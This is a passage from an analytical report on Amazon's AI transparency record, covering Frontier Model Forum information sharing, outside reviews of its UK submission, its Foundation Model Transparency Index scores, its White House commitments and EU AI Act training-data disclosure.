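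The categories exclude many subjects in a service card, such as fairness or accuracy in different languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) explains that the narrow scope puts the right technical teams in contact and keeps the information useful to them. The Forum has tried the scheme among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

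Members exchange information confidentially through legal and technical systems that the Forum built to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. A recipient may use what it learns only for listed safety and security purposes. If one company shares a set of jailbreaks, for example, a second company can test its own model against them, strengthen its filters or create training examples that teach the model to resist them. The second company cannot use the material simply to make a more capable product.

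The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum says the exchange has helped members make their models safer, but it describes the results collectively and does not identify any contribution by Amazon.

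As of May 2026, governments were not part of this exchange, and the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring how to share information with them. The Forum distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange to prevent harm, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specified kind of event. Amazon's membership therefore doesn't show that it reports incidents to governments. The Forum considers voluntary channels generally better for near-misses, but in 2023 the UK suggested that companies tell the authorities about near-misses as well as incidents.

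### Confidentiality and accountability

There are good reasons to keep much of this private. A working jailbreak is useful to attackers until developers fix it, and a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could be dangerous. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee in June that the Forum runs a private channel for threat information and publishes less sensitive work on its website. Because of these risks, experts review even the public material on hacking before it is released, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*.

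Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to admit weaknesses. In its May paper, the Frontier Model Forum warned that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties or competitive harm. A month later, the US government acted against Anthropic after Amazon, a fellow Forum member, reported a flaw in Anthropic's model. Amazon had found the flaw through its own testing, and there is no indication that it misused information received through the Forum. Still, a company might now hesitate to tell a competitor about a similar weakness in its own model.

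Outsiders cannot tell how much any one member contributes. The Forum's public statements would be the same whether Amazon was among the most active participants or received everyone else's warnings and offered few of its own. Those statements are also only partly independent evidence, because Amazon is a member of the Forum.

The Forum could publish how many items each member submits in each category without revealing their contents. These counts would reveal if a member shared nothing, but they would be a poor measure of the value of other members' contributions, since one serious vulnerability can matter more than a hundred minor jailbreaks. An independent auditor with confidential access could judge whether Amazon's contributions were useful and publish a conclusion without the dangerous details.

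## How outside reviewers scored Amazon's transparency

Outside reviewers gave Amazon poor marks for transparency in 2023 and roughly average ones by 2025. In October 2023 it came fifth of six in a review of the answers companies had sent the UK government, and last of ten in a broader index of what AI developers disclose. Changes in how the index works explain part of the later rise in its scores.

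### The Cambridge review of Amazon's submission

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published the review of the UK submissions. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues compared each company's answers with the 42 practices on the UK list. A company received 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score.

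Amazon scored 58%. Anthropic led with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each and OpenAI with 74%. Only Meta scored lower, with 48%. The reviewers found Amazon's submission short and less detailed than the others, but praised its section on the physical security of data centres.

On model reporting, the reviewers wrote that Amazon did not mention risk management or model cards, did not consider sharing more information with governments, and did not commit to third-party audits. The complaint about model cards is wrong in substance, because Amazon's whole answer was about service cards. The reviewers may have looked for the usual term, "model cards", or given no credit for a Titan card that did not exist yet.

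Their other criticisms are sounder. Amazon described no channel for telling governments about its models, although Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that none of the six companies did particularly well on this. Amazon described outside testers attacking its models, but such testing is narrower than an audit, and Amazon promised no audits. The criticism about risk management is fair for the reporting section, though Amazon discussed testing and monitoring elsewhere in its submission.

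Correcting the mistake about model cards would raise Amazon's score from 58% to at most about 60%, still far behind OpenAI, because each practice is worth no more than 2 of the 84 points. A bigger limitation is that Amazon was answering the government's September questions, not the list of practices, so the scores don't distinguish practices Amazon lacked from those it didn't write about.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

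The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers what a company makes public about its main AI model, in any document. Stanford-led researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. The questions fall into three groups: the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and what happens after release.

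| Edition | Amazon's score | Average | Companies scored | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 12 | 37 | 10 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 41 | 58 | 14 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 39 | About 41 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

Amazon's Titan Text came last in the researchers' 2023 scoring. Meta's Llama 2 came first with 54, according to Silicon Republic's *Leading AI models are lacking in transparency, report claims*. In Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023), Amazon spokesman Nathan Strauss said that Titan Text was still in private preview and that it would be "premature" to judge its transparency before general availability.

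The objection is reasonable for customer documentation, which Amazon was still writing. It is weaker for questions about training data and computing power, which Amazon could have answered because the model was already trained and in use by customers. Two years later, Amazon still withheld most of this information about Nova Premier, a fully released model, which earned only 6 of the 34 points for resources.

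Amazon's score then rose by 29 points in seven months. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records this as the third-largest gain among the eight companies scored in both editions, whose average gain was 19 points. The questions were the same, but the researchers now asked each company to submit its own report instead of searching for the answers themselves. Companies could earn points for facts they had never published, and did so on about 17 indicators on average. Some of Amazon's gain therefore came from submitting its own report, although the answers did become public. Titan Text had also left preview by then.

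The 2025 score is even harder to compare with the earlier ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often with a stricter standard. For example, a company could no longer earn a point by describing a language model as capable of "text generation". Amazon's two-point fall is therefore no evidence that it became more secretive, since it may have disclosed more and still lost points because the indicators were harder to meet.

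Amazon scored 25 points below the average in 2023, 17 below in 2024 and about 2 below in 2025, but the average covers different companies each year. The 2025 edition added xAI and Midjourney, whose scores of 14 each lowered the average, while IBM's 95 raised it. Without IBM, the remaining twelve companies averaged about 36, slightly below Amazon's score.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the index's December 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest. Amazon has no index score for Nova 2 or Ergo.

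### How Amazon won one point on risk and lost another

Two of the 2025 indicators show how the scoring works. One is whether the developer discloses the risks it considered while building the model. Amazon cited its service card and listed five categories: frontier risks (weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research), safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. The indicator requires only a complete list, so Amazon got the point.

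The next indicator asks whether the developer tested for those risks before release and published the results at the time of release. To win this point, a company needs precise figures for most of the risks on its own list. Amazon offered the following:

- From the service card, a finding that Nova models responded safely to over 90% of 2,400 harmful prompts.
- From its separate evaluation of frontier risks, scores such as 84% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge and about 80% on its own hacking challenges.
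- For automated AI research, a description of what the model could and couldn't do, without a score.
- For fairness, robustness and privacy, no figures.

Stanford CRFM judged that Amazon had covered two of five categories and withheld the point. Counting the risks one by one gives the same result, because Amazon gave figures for only three of eight. The count is eight because Amazon's safety category includes both harmful content and child sexual abuse material.

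The late publication of the frontier evaluation would also have been a problem, although the scorers did not cite it. Only four of the 13 companies won the point: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

This indicator can reward a company for listing less, because it scores each company against its own list. Amazon might have earned both points if it had left fairness, robustness and privacy off its list, even though it would have told the public less. To judge how open Amazon is about risk, readers have to look at the answers behind the score.

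### What Amazon withheld about Nova Premier

Nova Premier did slightly better than average on the model itself, with 15 of 30 points, and about average on what happens after release, with 18 of 36. The lowest scores were on these subjects:

| Subject | Points | Examples of what Amazon withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How it acquired training data | 2 of 12 | Names of public datasets; its web crawler and how sites can opt out |
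| What the data contains | 0 of 5 | Size; shares of each language and type of source |
| Computing power | 1 of 9 | Amount used; energy, carbon emissions and water |
| Basic facts about the model | 0 of 4 | Size and architecture |
| Usage | 1 of 5 | Number of queries; countries where people use it |
| Impact | 0 of 7 | Number of users; largest government contracts |

Amazon earned its single point for computing power just by saying that it trained the model on its own cloud. Many competitors were just as closed. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies scored zero for disclosing what their data contains, and ten disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Competition and copyright lawsuits give companies reasons to keep such facts private, but IBM earned every point for resources, so companies are choosing to be this secretive.

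Amazon did best on safeguards for the people and businesses using its model, where it scored all five points. This fits the purpose of its service cards, which Amazon writes mainly for customers. But the cards contributed little to the total. Amazon cited them in only four of its 100 answers, and two of those scored zero. For a third answer, on documentation for responsible use, the scorers credited AWS's responsible AI policy instead. The index score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the cards. Amazon's answers also help fill a gap in the record of card dates. They mention a service card for Nova Premier, so a card covering that model existed by about September 2025, when companies were revising their reports.

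Ergo would probably do better on some of these questions because its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are public (Moore, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*, 2026). Amazon lost a point in 2025 for keeping Nova Premier's weights private. It also withheld Nova Premier's size, whereas *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. But open weights don't guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their flagship models and averaged only 30 points in 2025.

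### Points for disclosure

On most indicators, a company earns a point for a clear answer, whatever the answer is. Amazon earned its point on coordination with governments this way. It earned another point for its process for reporting flaws, even though it bans researchers from sharing their findings.

A company can also lose a point that it would have earned by answering "no." Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it had no public disclosures about whistleblower protection, and scored zero. It would have earned the point by saying that it had no such policy. A few indicators do depend on conduct. Amazon said that no third party had direct access to Nova Premier's training data, but it scored zero because that point requires actual access.

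The researchers score what companies tell them, and two of Amazon's answers appear to conflict. Amazon received a point for saying that it provides no specialised access to Nova models, which the index defines to include early access. It received another for describing a private trial of Nova Premier with outside customers. The first answer may cover only the period after release, which would resolve the conflict.

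The index can still prompt companies to disclose new facts. Amazon first answered "No disclosure" about the stages of Nova Premier's release, then described the private trial in a later update and received the point. Scores across all companies rose by almost 10 points on average while the researchers discussed draft results with the developers.

Amazon also lost a point because its list of commitments to governments was incomplete. It listed the G7 code of conduct and AI safety summits "in the U.S. and Seoul", where "U.S." may be a mistake for "UK", but left out the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in July 2023.

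### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how well 16 companies had kept those commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two authors scored every item separately. They agreed on about three quarters of the items, and the whole team discussed the rest.

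Amazon met 20 of the 30 indicators, or 67%, which put it level with Meta in fifth place. The average was 53%. Two of the commitments correspond closely to what the UK asked about:

| Commitment | Amazon | Average | What Amazon missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 (86%) | 64% | Reporting on adversarial testing |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 (75%) | 53% | Sharing information with government |

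Amazon scored well on public reporting partly because most of the indicators concern capabilities, limitations, and appropriate or inappropriate uses, which are the main contents of its service cards. The missing item is adversarial testing, which the cards cover only briefly.

The original scope clause compared each new model with the industry's best. For the companies that signed in September, the White House broadened the clause by comparing each new model with the company's own best instead. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model. Amazon's 86% therefore measures how far it followed the commitment in practice, including where the original wording may not have bound it.

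The information-sharing score of 75% overstates Amazon's transparency more, because it is better evidence that Amazon had joined the right bodies than that it had shared information with them. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the NIST consortium on AI safety. The point for joining a forum that shares information about risks went largely to members of the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon was a member by the end of 2024, but the formal sharing agreement came later.

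Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Any private reports from Amazon to officials would not have counted unless Amazon had published evidence of them. Still, the result is consistent with what Amazon later told Stanford.

These scores are not entirely independent of the transparency index. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, and the White House study borrowed its method from the index's first edition.

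### Training data and EU law

Voluntary reviews have had little effect on what Amazon says about training data, but the EU's AI Act now requires some disclosure. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose AI models have had to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. For models already on the EU market by then, the deadline is 2 August 2027, which applies to Nova Premier if it was on sale there. Nova 2 Lite launched on 2 December 2025, so its summary was due at launch if Amazon offered the model in the EU.

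The AI Accountability Lab's *Amazon Nova 2* reports that researchers at Trinity College Dublin looked for a summary and could not find one, so they left every grade blank. The lab did not date its finding, and Amazon may have published a summary since, or put one somewhere the researchers did not look. The finding is a reason to ask Amazon for the document, but it does not prove that the company broke the law.

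The AI Accountability Lab grades training-data summaries on how well they cover public datasets, private data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Amazon had withheld most of these details about Nova Premier from the transparency index, where the only consequence was a lower score. The EU AI Act's requirement to publish a summary also applies to Ergo if Amazon offers it in the EU. The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its technical documentation requirements, but not from the summary.
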